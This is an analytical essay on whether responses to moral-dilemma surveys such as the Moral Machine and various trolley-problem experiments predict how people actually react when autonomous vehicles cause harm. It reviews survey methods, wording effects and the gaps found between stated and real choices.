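# Do answers to machine dilemmas predict how people react when AI causes real harm?

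## What dilemma surveys are supposed to predict

A dilemma survey asks people which of two harmful outcomes a person or machine should choose. The best known is the Moral Machine, a website where more than two million people decided whom a driverless car should spare when it could not spare everyone. When the results appeared in October 2018, Edmond Awad, the computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who led the work, said in an article carried by Valley News that policymakers did not have to cater to the public's preferences but did need to know them "to expect a possible reaction when something happens". For example, he said, there might be some public reaction if a car gave a child no special treatment in an accident.

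The printed version of *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) makes a bolder claim. In it, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues warned policymakers who give children no special status to prepare for "the strong backlash that will inevitably occur" on the day a driverless car sacrifices children in a dilemma. This prediction is easier to prove wrong than a claim that backlash "might" occur. It rests on stated preferences, meaning what people say should be done, or say they would do, when their answers have no consequences. Whether such answers predict how people act after actual harm is a question of predictive validity, which is how well an earlier measure forecasts a later outcome.

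### How the Moral Machine worked

The site opened in June 2016, and the 2018 paper covers decisions made up to December 2017. Each dilemma showed drawings of two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident, and the visitor clicked on the one they found preferable. In one published example, the car's brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its own three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* (2018) noted that there was no time pressure. After 13 dilemmas, the site displayed a summary of whom the visitor had spared and sacrificed most, which visitors could share with friends.

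The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six of them got two dilemmas each per session:

- species (humans or pets)
- number of characters
- age
- gender
- physical fitness
- social status

The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random. The other three factors varied alongside the main ones: whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

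This was a forced choice, with no option to treat the parties equally or decline to choose. The designers deliberately left out any option to slow down and stop the car, so that visitors could not avoid the dilemma. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the format itself produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally.

By the end of 2017 the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues summarised them with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability that an option is chosen when one of its features changes and the others vary at random. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. Since one group or the other had to die, this means users spared the young in about three of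 every four choices.

Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people who crossed legally and, to a lesser degree, women, the fit and people of high status. They cared little whether the car swerved or stayed on course. Nicholas Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts at Lowell, objected in Valley News that the cutoff between the three "strong" preferences and the rest was arbitrary. The cutoff hardly matters for the forecast about children, because the age effect is large under any cutoff.

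This kind of average is a limited basis for forecasting. It could be 0.49 because a quarter of users favour the old, or because nearly everyone favours the young but lets other features decide some of the cases. Users also make the same click whether they care deeply or hardly at all, so a lopsided split is weak evidence of how many people would be angry enough to act.

The users were also volunteers. Among the roughly half a million who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, men outnumbered women three to one and the most common age was 18. To check whether this skewed the results, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The effects kept the same direction and order, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. This suggests that imbalances in those four traits don't explain the overall American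 pattern. Reweighting can't correct for other traits that make people more likely to use such a site.

They also cited patterns between countries as evidence of external validity. People in countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to the American ones (a correlation of 0.49), and people in countries with a stronger rule of law were harder on jaywalkers. These correlations are decent evidence that the answers reflect something real about the respondents' societies. But nobody in 2018 could compare the answers with reactions to a driverless car that had sacrificed a child, so the correlations are not evidence that the answers predict reactions to real harm. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Moral Machine as "a validated instrument for measuring moral preferences" and scores language models by the distance between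 their nine AMCEs and the human ones, but an instrument validated for measuring preferences may still be bad at forecasting reactions.

### What the authors claimed, and what they did not

The project's researchers did not want the poll to decide policy, although some critics accuse them of writing ethics by majority vote. The 2018 paper states that policymakers need not follow the public on sparing children and should not treat the data as the final word. Awad wrote in *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, an essay for Behavioral Scientist, that the preferences "are not meant to instruct" programmers or regulators, and he called some of them troubling, such as the preference for people of higher status. Iyad Rahwan, who oversaw the project at MIT, told Valley News that public opinion should be taken with "a grain of salt". *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020)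 also favored leaving ethical trade-offs to policy experts rather than a referendum, but allowed that experts who could not agree might use the public's answers as a tie-breaker.

The argument for dilemma surveys is that people will push back if their views about what is acceptable are ignored. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, explains how. People who dislike a machine's ethics can refuse to buy it or vote out the officials who allow it, and then the machine does no good to anyone, however sound its principles. The paper takes no side on whether governments should accommodate the public or try to persuade it, but argues that they have to know what people find acceptable in either case.

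In the 2020 article, Awad and colleagues also predicted reactions in particular countries to a rule that cars should protect law-abiding pedestrians at the expense of jaywalkers. Because the preference for sparing the law-abiding varies in strength between countries, they expected the rule to be well received in the Netherlands and Singapore but thought it might "stir anger" in the United States, Sweden and Britain. This prediction is more useful than the one about children because it names places where the reaction should be weaker.

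They also addressed the objection that stated preferences diverge from real actions. They agreed that the two diverge in many contexts but said this did not matter for their purpose. They wanted to record what people think is best from the comfort of an armchair, because a car, unlike a panicking driver, can carry out that judgment.

That is a good answer to the question of how to program the car, but it doesn't help forecast a backlash. A backlash is how people behave in a real situation after somebody has been hurt, so the gap between what people say and what they do matters here too. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues clearly wanted the forecast as well. In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, they wrote of the need to anticipate "how the public will actually feel", so as to avoid deaths that offend people and derail the industry. They explained that they had only hypothetical choices because there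 were no real consumer choices to record yet. Azim Shariff, a co-author, was more cautious in Scientific American, saying the team did not know how preferences in an online game translate into behavior.

### Four things that "acceptance" can mean

"Backlash" and "acceptance" are loose words, and a forecast that uses them can come true in one sense and fail in another. Awad's essay gives lower adoption and more protests as examples of pushback. After an incident there are four outcomes to keep apart:

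- **Attitudes**: what people tell pollsters about the technology.
- **Use**: whether they go on buying it or riding in it.
- **Blame**: whom they hold responsible (the manufacturer, a human in the car, the victim) and how severely.
- **Rules**: what legislators, regulators and courts impose.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online studies with American participants. In the first, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants still approved, though less strongly, when they imagined a family member in the car with them.

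In the sixth study, 393 people rated how likely they were to consider buying a driverless car. The median was 59 out of 100 if the government did not regulate the car's algorithm, and 21 if the government required it to minimise casualties. In the fifth study, people rated their agreement with enforcing the sacrifice by law below the midpoint of the scale, on average, in every scenario, including the one in which an algorithm sacrifices one life to save ten.

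Someone who had only the 76% figure would have predicted that self-sacrificing cars would sell well and that laws requiring them would be popular. Answers to the same researchers' other questions contradicted both predictions. The purchase questions were also hypothetical, and the researchers warned that the gap might not persist. Their surveys did not measure blame, which they listed as a topic for further study. They asked whether a buyer who knowingly picked one algorithm over another would share responsibility for what it did.

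An old result in psychology helps explain the pattern. *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) reviewed research on attitudes and conduct and found strong relations only where the two matched closely in at least their target and action. The target of the Moral Machine's question is a car's choice of victim. Someone deciding whether to take a driverless taxi home is thinking about the ride, its price and their own safety, while a regulator has a statute to apply. On this view, a dilemma survey should predict answers to similar poll questions better than it predicts whether people use the technology or how it is regulated, because other considerations also affect those decisions.

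### Three ways a prediction can fail

Even when the outcome to be predicted is fixed, a survey can be wrong in different ways. The simplest is a level gap, a difference between the share of people who say they would do something and the share who do it. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal (2004), in *Explaining the discrepancy between intentions and actions*, had 160 college students vote on contributing $8 to a scholarship fund, both hypothetically and with real payment. The hypothetical votes overstated the students' willingness to pay. Economists call this difference between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias.

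A survey with a large level gap can still succeed at individual-level prediction, which means that people who say they would do something are more likely to do it than people who say they wouldn't, whatever the overall shares. Suppose a pollster asks 100 customers of a driverless taxi service whether they would stop riding if one of the cars killed a child to save its passenger, and this later happens.

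| | Stopped riding | Kept riding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would stop | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Said they would keep riding | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The poll predicted 60 departures but the company lost only 20 customers, so the poll overestimated the backlash by a factor of three. The answers did help identify who would leave, since 30% of those who said they would leave did so, compared with 5% of the others.

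A poll can also predict the total correctly without predicting which customers will leave. If 36 of the 60 customers who said they would stop riding had stopped, along with 24 of the other 40, the total would have matched the poll exactly, but both groups would have left at the same rate of 60%.

Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, offer a reason to expect the pattern in the table. They build on an idea of the psychologist Donald T. Campbell: acts that express the same attitude differ in difficulty, and the stronger a person's attitude, the harder the acts they will perform. Giving up a convenient taxi is harder than ticking a box, so fewer people do it, but most of those who do also ticked the box.

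When Kaiser and Wilson applied the model to the 1984 American presidential election, the chance of telling a Reagan voter from a Mondale voter rose from 58% to 88% once people's attitudes to the two candidates were known. This is about as favourable a case as possible, because the attitudes concerned the candidates on the ballot and voting takes little effort. The votes were also self-reported.

The Moral Machine's forecast of a "strong backlash" over children concerns the level of reaction, so hypothetical bias could make it wrong. Its forecast about jaywalkers in Singapore and Sweden concerns the order of countries rather than of people, and could still hold even if people everywhere protested far less than their answers suggested.

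A prediction can also fail because the survey depends on a feature that real incidents lack. In the Moral Machine, a child dies because the car spared someone else. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to Fox News, the issue was whether the car had been cautious enough near a school, and the story mentioned no second group of potential victims. An outcry after such a crash would look like the reaction Awad foresaw but be poor evidence for his forecast, since people can be angry about an injured child without having a view on whom the car should hit instead. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, similarly complained in Valley News in 2018 that the moral choice that matters comes earlier, when engineers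 decide how to keep the car out of the dilemma.

The researchers' reply to this has some force. They regarded the dilemma as a stylised form of a trade-off that arises all the time in driving. A car between a truck and a cyclist, for instance, shifts risk to one when it gives the other more room, and over millions of miles such shifts add up. In the example from the 2020 article, two programs each cause 20 deaths where human drivers would have caused 100. One kills 15 passengers and five cyclists, the other kills one passenger and 19 cyclists, and somebody has to decide which is better. Bonnefon and colleagues noted in their chapter on the opt-out problem that many regulators had already banned "killer grilles", the metal bars on the front of some cars, because they did disproportionate harm to people outside the vehicle.

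The trade-off is real, but it is visible only in the totals across many crashes. The public could react to it only after someone compiled the deaths by type of victim and published them.

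## How the question format shapes the answer

The forecast of a backlash over children starts from one number, the Moral Machine's age effect of 0.49. Researchers have since posed similar dilemmas in other formats, and some of the preferences found in the Moral Machine hold up much better than others.

### How paired choices become a preference

The AMCE comes from political science. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed it in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* for experiments in which people choose between two invented presidential candidates, or two would-be immigrants, who differ in many ways at once. Someone who picks the older candidate may be reacting to his religion or his job. If researchers vary every feature at random, the other features balance out on average, and any remaining difference in how often people choose older and younger candidates is due to age. The method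 doesn't require a theory of how people decide.

For the Moral Machine's age dilemmas, the formula is:

AMCE = sum over all s of w(s) × [P(young spared in s) − P(old spared in s)]

Here s is one combination of the other features, w(s) is the share of dilemmas with that combination, and P is the share of users who spare the group. In an invented example with four equally common scenarios, a young group and an old group of pedestrians are on the road, and only one group is crossing legally.

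| Who crosses legally | Who dies if the car stays on course | Spare the young | Spare the old | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The young | The old | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| The young | The young | 86% | 14% | 0.72 |
| The old | The old | 64% | 36% | 0.28 |
| The old | The young | 58% | 42% | 0.16 |

The four differences average 0.49, the same as the real age effect. In the same choices, users spared the law-abiding group in 90%, 86%, 36% and 42% of cases, or 63.5% on average, so the AMCE for obeying the law is 0.635 − 0.365 = 0.27. They kept the car on course 52.5% of the time, which gives an AMCE of only 0.05.

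The size of the age effect depends on the mix of scenarios. If the two scenarios with jaywalking young people came up three times as often as the other two, the effect would fall from 0.49 to about 0.36, even if nobody changed their answers. The Moral Machine used a randomising algorithm to set its mix, and there is no reason to expect real crashes to have the same mix.

The AMCE also leaves out how strongly people prefer their choice, since every choice counts the same. To capture this, Hainmueller and colleagues also asked participants to rate each candidate from one to seven, but the Moral Machine's dilemmas had no such rating.

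The AMCE also doesn't measure what people would tolerate. Users of the site were asked "What should the self-driving car do?", not whether they would put up with a car that did the opposite. Predicting backlash requires an answer to the second question, because a person can want cars to spare children without strongly objecting to a car that ignores age.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

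Bigman and Gray tested the effect of forcing a choice. In April 2019 they surveyed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, recruited to resemble each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person answered eight questions, one for each Moral Machine factor except species. About half of the participants could only choose which group the car should kill, for example children or elderly people. The others could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

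With two options, the answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. This is good evidence that self-selection among the site's users did not cause its overall pattern, at least in these two countries. Awad and colleagues had also found that no preference reversed when they split their users by age, gender, income, education, politics or religion.

Of people forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those given a third option, to treat both equally, chose it. When equal treatment was offered, it was the most common answer on every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Bigman and Gray argued, for example, that a forced choice between black and white victims might reveal a bias, but that would not mean people wanted to share the road with racist cars.

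In another of their studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9% preferred the one that ignored personal features such as age, gender and status. This is weaker evidence about age than it looks, because the other car used all the personal features together. Anyone who wanted children spared but disliked a rule favouring the rich had to give up one of those preferences.

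Awad and colleagues replied that Moral Machine users who wanted age-blind cars could have ignored age and decided on some other feature, since every dilemma involved at least two features. They added that if millions had done this, the age effect would have been near zero. They are correct, but that is a lot to expect of users, who would have had to work out that they could vote against using a feature by consistently ignoring it.

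Their second point was that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which could equally have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a further study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on half the questions the share choosing it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, and on jaywalking 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

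The third point relied on unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine users could adjust a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, status, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course. For species, number of lives, age and obeying the law, the most common position was not the midpoint, and the answers clearly leaned the same way as in the dilemmas. Status was the only factor on which the slider answers clearly differed from the dilemma answers.

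Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the dilemmas they had just answered, which makes the slider answers more similar to the dilemma answers. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at users who had moved a given slider. That reduces the concern, but those users had still seen the estimate first.

A later experiment made the third option more concrete. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that "equally" does not tell a car what to do. They preferred to speak of impartiality, which only rules out deciding by personal features and so needs a further rule. They gave 102 people dilemmas about age, gender and status in which the third option was to stay on course, to choose at random, or to alternate between the two kinds of victim. Comparing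 their results with Bigman and Gray's shows how much the wording may matter for age:

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated rule (stay on course, random or alternate) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

In the last row, everyone who rejected the impartial option on age chose to save the child. The samples differ, and the last one is small, so wording may not account for the whole drop. Still, hardly anyone wants a car that favours one gender, however the question is worded, while on age a large majority for equal treatment gives way to a majority for saving the young.

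Bigman and Gray showed that a lopsided result in a forced choice is not evidence that people want the car to discriminate. Most people don't want it to discriminate by gender, fitness or status. Awad and colleagues showed that the share choosing equality also depends on wording, and that the forced choice alone does not explain the preference for the young. Neither team measured how people would react to a car that had followed the rule they rejected. Paulo and colleagues cite closer evidence from Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara, whose participants were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, even one they did not favour. If that holds after a real crash, a rule that spares children by sacrificing the old could also cause a backlash.

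### Approving of a car, buying it and requiring it

Bonnefon and colleagues changed what they asked about rather than the list of options. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people (76% in the first study), but they were reluctant to buy such cars or have the law require them.

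Among 451 people, 23% thought a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian, but the share rose towards 76% as the number of pedestrians grew. Another 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy different cars. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice both passengers and 50 for one that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

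Another study separated concern for oneself from dislike of sacrifice in general. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy it. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for buying it themselves. An algorithm that killed a pedestrian to save ten people did well on all three.

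Average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was also low, at about 40 out of 100, even when an algorithm could save ten lives. These are all gaps between answers people gave before any incident. Nobody bought a car, so the gaps can't show that people act differently from what they say.

Kopecky, Jirout Košová and colleagues (2022), in *How virtue signalling makes us better*, found a similar split among 2,769 volunteers, mostly Czech. They offered three types of car: one that protects its passengers above all else, one that minimises deaths even if its passengers die, and one that never intervenes. They varied who the choice was for and whether others could see it.

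| Choice | Protects passengers | Minimises deaths | Never intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own car, secret | 45.2% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Own car, visible to all | 30.0% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| Own child's car, secret | 66.6% | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| Only legal type, secret vote | 20.6% | 66.9% | 12.5% |
| Only legal type, public vote | 17.1% | 69.9% | 13.0% |

Support for the self-protective car fell by 15 points when people chose in public instead of in secret. Of those who picked the casualty-minimising car in public, 24% picked the self-protective one in secret. This looks like social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Who the choice applied to had a larger effect. In secret, support for the self-protective car was 46 points higher when people chose for their own child than when they voted on a rule for everyone.

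The Czech and American answers on regulation also don't necessarily contradict each other, because the questions differed. Kopecky and colleagues asked Czechs which type of car they would vote for if only one were to be legal, and two thirds chose casualty-minimising cars. Bonnefon and colleagues asked Americans whether the government should impose the sacrifice at all. Someone can consistently oppose a mandate and still know which one they would choose.

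There are reasons to be cautious about the exact Czech percentages. The five questions appeared on one page, which may have encouraged people to give different answers to each. The volunteers came through the researchers' own website and Facebook page and answered a 90-minute questionnaire. Kopecky and colleagues did not claim to know what these people would actually buy.

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) checked whether people hide selfish views from researchers in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*. They asked 1,380 people in Germany to imagine being a pedestrian whom a driverless car could save only by killing its five passengers. One group said directly whether the car should do so. The others saw a statement that it should next to a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they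 agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither. This kept each person's view of the dilemma secret, but they were still answering a researcher.

No single answer reveals a person's view, but the researchers can work out the overall share because 15.8% of Germans are born in those two months. If 40% of people want the passengers sacrificed, about 57% should answer "both or neither", compared with about 43% if 60% want it. The direct question gave 41.0% and the confidential one 40.1%, which is no real difference. The method can detect embarrassment. In a study early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 94.5% of people said directly that they washed their hands properly, but the confidential estimate was 78.1%.

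The German and Czech results are compatible. People apparently conceal little from researchers when they answer an online questionnaire, but they expect to choose differently when neighbours can see what they drive. So lying in surveys is probably not the main threat to these forecasts, although Mayer and colleagues tested only one dilemma.

A larger problem is that surveys mostly ask people to answer as onlookers. In four other experiments, Mayer and colleagues randomly assigned people to imagine being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those imagining themselves as pedestrians were always the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those imagining themselves as the passenger were the least willing. In all three roles, people favoured saving the larger group more strongly as it grew, which suggests that onlookers are not the only ones who care about numbers.

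### When nobody knows who will be hit

In all of these dilemmas, the outcomes are certain. Awad and colleagues admitted in 2018 that it was technologically unrealistic for their car to detect exactly who was in front of it and predict who would die. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) used probabilities instead, in two experiments with a total of 1,638 people. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (Kahl, 2021) describes both experiments in some detail.

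In the first experiment, a car suddenly encounters a pedestrian. If it brakes and stays in its lane, it has a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting and killing the pedestrian. If it swerves, it will certainly miss the pedestrian but may hit a bystander, and the chance of that is either 50% or unknown. Some participants judged a human driver and others a driverless car.

When both risks were 50%, participants favoured staying in the lane, although someone who only wanted to minimise expected deaths would be indifferent. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, they wanted the driverless car to stay even if it had an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, but they did not apply the same rule to a human driver. More people also said that a driverless car should never swerve. A sensible reason, Kahl suggests, is that if cars always brake in their lane, other people can predict what they will do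 and keep out of the way.

The second experiment tested whether knowing the outcome changes these judgments. Participants considered only driverless cars, with risks that were either 50% or unknown, and learned whether anyone had been hit. A collision hardly reduced the moral acceptability of braking in the lane, but it sharply reduced that of swerving.

This result is more relevant to a backlash than anything in the Moral Machine because participants were judging a car that had already hurt someone. It implies that a company whose car swerves into a bystander will face more condemnation than one whose car brakes and hits the person in front of it, even if the odds were the same. The crash was invented, however, so this is still only a prediction about real crashes.

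The car that never intervenes was the least popular type in the Czech survey, and the Moral Machine found only a weak preference for staying on course, probably because those dilemmas often let a swerve save more people for certain. Meder and colleagues instead offered one possible victim on each side and uncertain odds. Paulo and colleagues, who also had one victim on each side, found that staying on course was the most popular impartial rule, chosen 76% of the time, against 67% for a random choice and 61% for alternation. People seem to treat braking in lane as the default but give it up when swerving clearly saves more lives. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, likewise found people willing to let a car swerve onto a sidewalk to save more lives.

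### Which preferences survive

The preference for saving more lives changes least with the question format. It appears in the forced choices, on the sliders, in the American, British, Czech and German surveys, and when people can choose equal treatment. It weakens when people choose a car for themselves or their children, so it is a reasonable basis for predicting what people will say about a rule for everyone, but a poor one for predicting which car they will buy.

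People's judgment of braking in lane when the outcome is uncertain is also a good candidate, particularly for predicting blame, since it is the only one of these judgments that researchers tested with people who knew the outcome. The evidence for it is more limited, because the hindsight result comes from a single experiment.

The preference for people who cross legally is a borderline case. It shows up clearly on the sliders, but when participants could also choose equal treatment, a majority favored legal crossers under only one of two wordings. The forecast about jaywalkers also depends on how countries compare, and Bigman and Gray tested only people in the United States and Britain. Nobody knows whether Singapore and Sweden would keep their places in the ranking if people there could also choose equal treatment.

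The question's wording changes the strength of the preference for the young, but not its direction. Almost nobody wants cars to favour the old, but the share who would have the car favour the young rather than follow an impartial rule ranges from at most 23% under one wording to 59% under another. These answers support a forecast that some people will object to an age-blind car, but not that a "strong backlash" "will inevitably occur".

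Most people reject the preferences for saving women, the fit and people of high status when they have the option, so a forecaster should not expect anger at a car that ignores those preferences.

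## Whether people act as they said they would in a moral dilemma

People who forecast a backlash from survey answers assume that what respondents say on a screen predicts what they will do when the harm is real. Researchers can't stage a fatal crash to test this, but psychologists have staged smaller dilemmas with real money, real electric shocks and, in the best-known case, live mice. Most of these are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The trolley problem is the standard example of a sacrificial dilemma, a choice between letting several people come to harm and harming fewer people to prevent it.

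An experiment that asks one group what they would do and puts another group in the real situation can measure only the difference between the groups' overall responses. To test whether answers predict individual behavior, researchers need an earlier answer and a later choice from the same person. Few have collected both, and the dispute over the mice experiment is largely about what one such attempt showed.

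### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues had people choose between keeping money and reducing a stranger's pain. Each participant met someone who posed as another volunteer but worked for the researchers. The participant also felt a mild sample shock and received a £20 note. In each of 20 rounds, participants could spend up to £1 to weaken the other person's next shock, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random multiplier could raise the money they had kept to as much as £200. After each decision, they watched the other person's hand react on what they believed was a live video feed but was actually a recording of real shocks.

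The 20 people in the real version kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said they would keep an average of only £1.53. Just 7% of them said they would keep any money at the other person's expense, whereas everyone in the real version kept some. The researchers also asked 88 other people to predict the difference, and 74% wrongly expected participants to be kinder when the shocks were real.

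Some of this gap could come from the format. The people who read the description made one decision, while those in the laboratory made 20 small ones and could pay on most rounds and still end up with a few pounds. FeldmanHall and colleagues also tested three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real one: a longer description, a computer task with all 20 rounds, and a full rehearsal in which people met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock but only imagined the money and the later shocks. People kept more at each step, and the 15 people in the full rehearsal kept almost exactly as much as those with real money.

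The groups were small, but the result suggests that the sparse description caused much of the gap, perhaps more than the lack of consequences did. The Moral Machine uses drawings and short captions, so it is closer to the sparse description than to the rehearsal. A survey that gave people more of the experience might predict their behavior better.

Because the participants also stood to profit from the harm, the experiment is more relevant to someone buying a car that protects its passengers than to an onlooker with a view on whom the car should hit. Different people took part in each version, so we can't tell from the results whether the people who promised to be most generous would also have paid the most.

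### Lost meals and lost winnings

Natalie Gold, Briony Pulford and Andrew Colman built trolley problems in which the person deciding gained nothing and other people suffered small but real losses. In one, participants at the University of Leicester read about children in a Ugandan orphanage, each of whom had been allotted money for one meal. A ball then rolled across the screen towards photographs of five children, who would lose their meals if it reached them. Participants had 11 seconds to click a switch that sent the ball towards a sixth child instead. The researchers did deduct the lost meals from their donation.

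Colman, Gold and Pulford report in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants in this experiment clicked the switch. When other people read a description of the task, 91% of the British and 73% of the Chinese said they would. People therefore overstated their readiness to act, by 11 percentage points among the British and 24 among the Chinese. The time limit may explain some of this gap, because anyone who hesitated too long counted as refusing. In addition, the Chinese participants did the real task in English, but the description was in Chinese.

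The British group was more willing to intervene than the other group in both versions. The ranking of two groups can therefore stay the same even when their level of willingness changes, and the forecast about jaywalkers in Singapore and Sweden depends on this. However, this is a single comparison between fairly small groups recruited at one British university.

For *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), the same team ran a quiz with 202 people, some playing and the rest watching. Once six players had won at least £10, the researchers stopped the quiz and announced that five of the six were about to lose their winnings. They gave 58 other participants the option of pressing a button that would save the five players' winnings but cost the sixth player £10. Other participants, called observers, said whether someone given that option should press the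 button.

About 78% of the people with the button pressed it, but only 57% of the observers who took a side said that the person should. The observers' answers also depended on whether they were players or audience members. When audience members judged a player, 78% favoured pressing, which matches what people did. When players judged an audience member, only 36% favoured it. Someone who had asked only the players about audience members would have expected most people not to press the button.

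Asking people whether the act was right would not have predicted their behavior any better. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 9 (definitely right), those with the button rated pressing it 4.22 on average, slightly on the wrong side, and the observers rated it 4.45. Gold and colleagues suggested that practical considerations may count alongside moral ones. If so, people can do something they consider slightly wrong without being inconsistent, and a survey that covers only right and wrong will miss some of their reasons for acting.

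People online had also considered the quiz as an imaginary scenario, and they were somewhat more inclined to say that an audience member should press the button than that a player should. In the laboratory, by contrast, 47% of observers were in favour when the button belonged to an audience member and 67% when it belonged to a player. Both differences are close to the threshold of statistical significance, so this reversal is only suggestive.

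In a further study, *Do as I say, don't do as I do* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015), participants could save the five children's meals either by clicking the switch or by dragging the single child's photograph into the path of the ball. Dragging the photograph imitates the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. People generally condemn the push much more than the switch. Participants in this study also judged the two methods differently, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often people used them.

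Colman and colleagues also found that people who considered the act more right were more likely to do it. Moral judgments can apparently help identify who will act while exaggerating how much behaviour changes from one situation to another. But the judgments were about the same real decision, so this was an easier test than predicting behaviour from an earlier survey.

### Five mice or one

Critics of dilemma surveys cite the experiment in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) more than any other. At Ghent University in Belgium, 208 students filled in an online questionnaire with ten hypothetical dilemmas. For each, they rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for the sake of more people, from 1 (absolutely inappropriate) to 5 (absolutely appropriate). One to two weeks later, the researchers invited them to the laboratory one at a time. Fifteen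 never came and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, leaving 192.

In the laboratory, each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. The timer started at once. The researchers never intended to shock any animal, and nothing happened when the timer reached zero. A separate group of 83 students completed the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

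Of the students who faced the mice, 16% left the five to their shock. Among those who only imagined it, 34% said they would. This level gap runs in the opposite direction to the one with the orphans' meals:

| Choice | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Move the loss of a meal to one child (British) | 91% | 80% |
| Move the loss of a meal to one child (Chinese) | 73% | 49% |
| Move the shock to one mouse | 66% | 84% |

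Each row compares different groups of people, so chance differences add some noise. Even so, no simple correction, such as subtracting ten points from what people say they would do, would fit all three rows.

In a reply to their critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) suggested why the two experiments might differ. The orphans' meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children benefited whatever the participants did, and each decision took effect weeks later on another continent. The mice were in the room and seemed about to feel pain. On this view, the direction of the gap depends on the kind of harm and how close it is. This is still a guess, because nobody has varied these features one at a time in both real and hypothetical dilemmas.

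Bostyn and colleagues suggested two reasons why the students who imagined the mice were more reluctant. People with no experience of such a choice may misjudge what they would do, or they may give the answer that makes them look good. The German survey by Mayer and colleagues found hardly any concealment in online answers to a dilemma, which slightly supports the first explanation.

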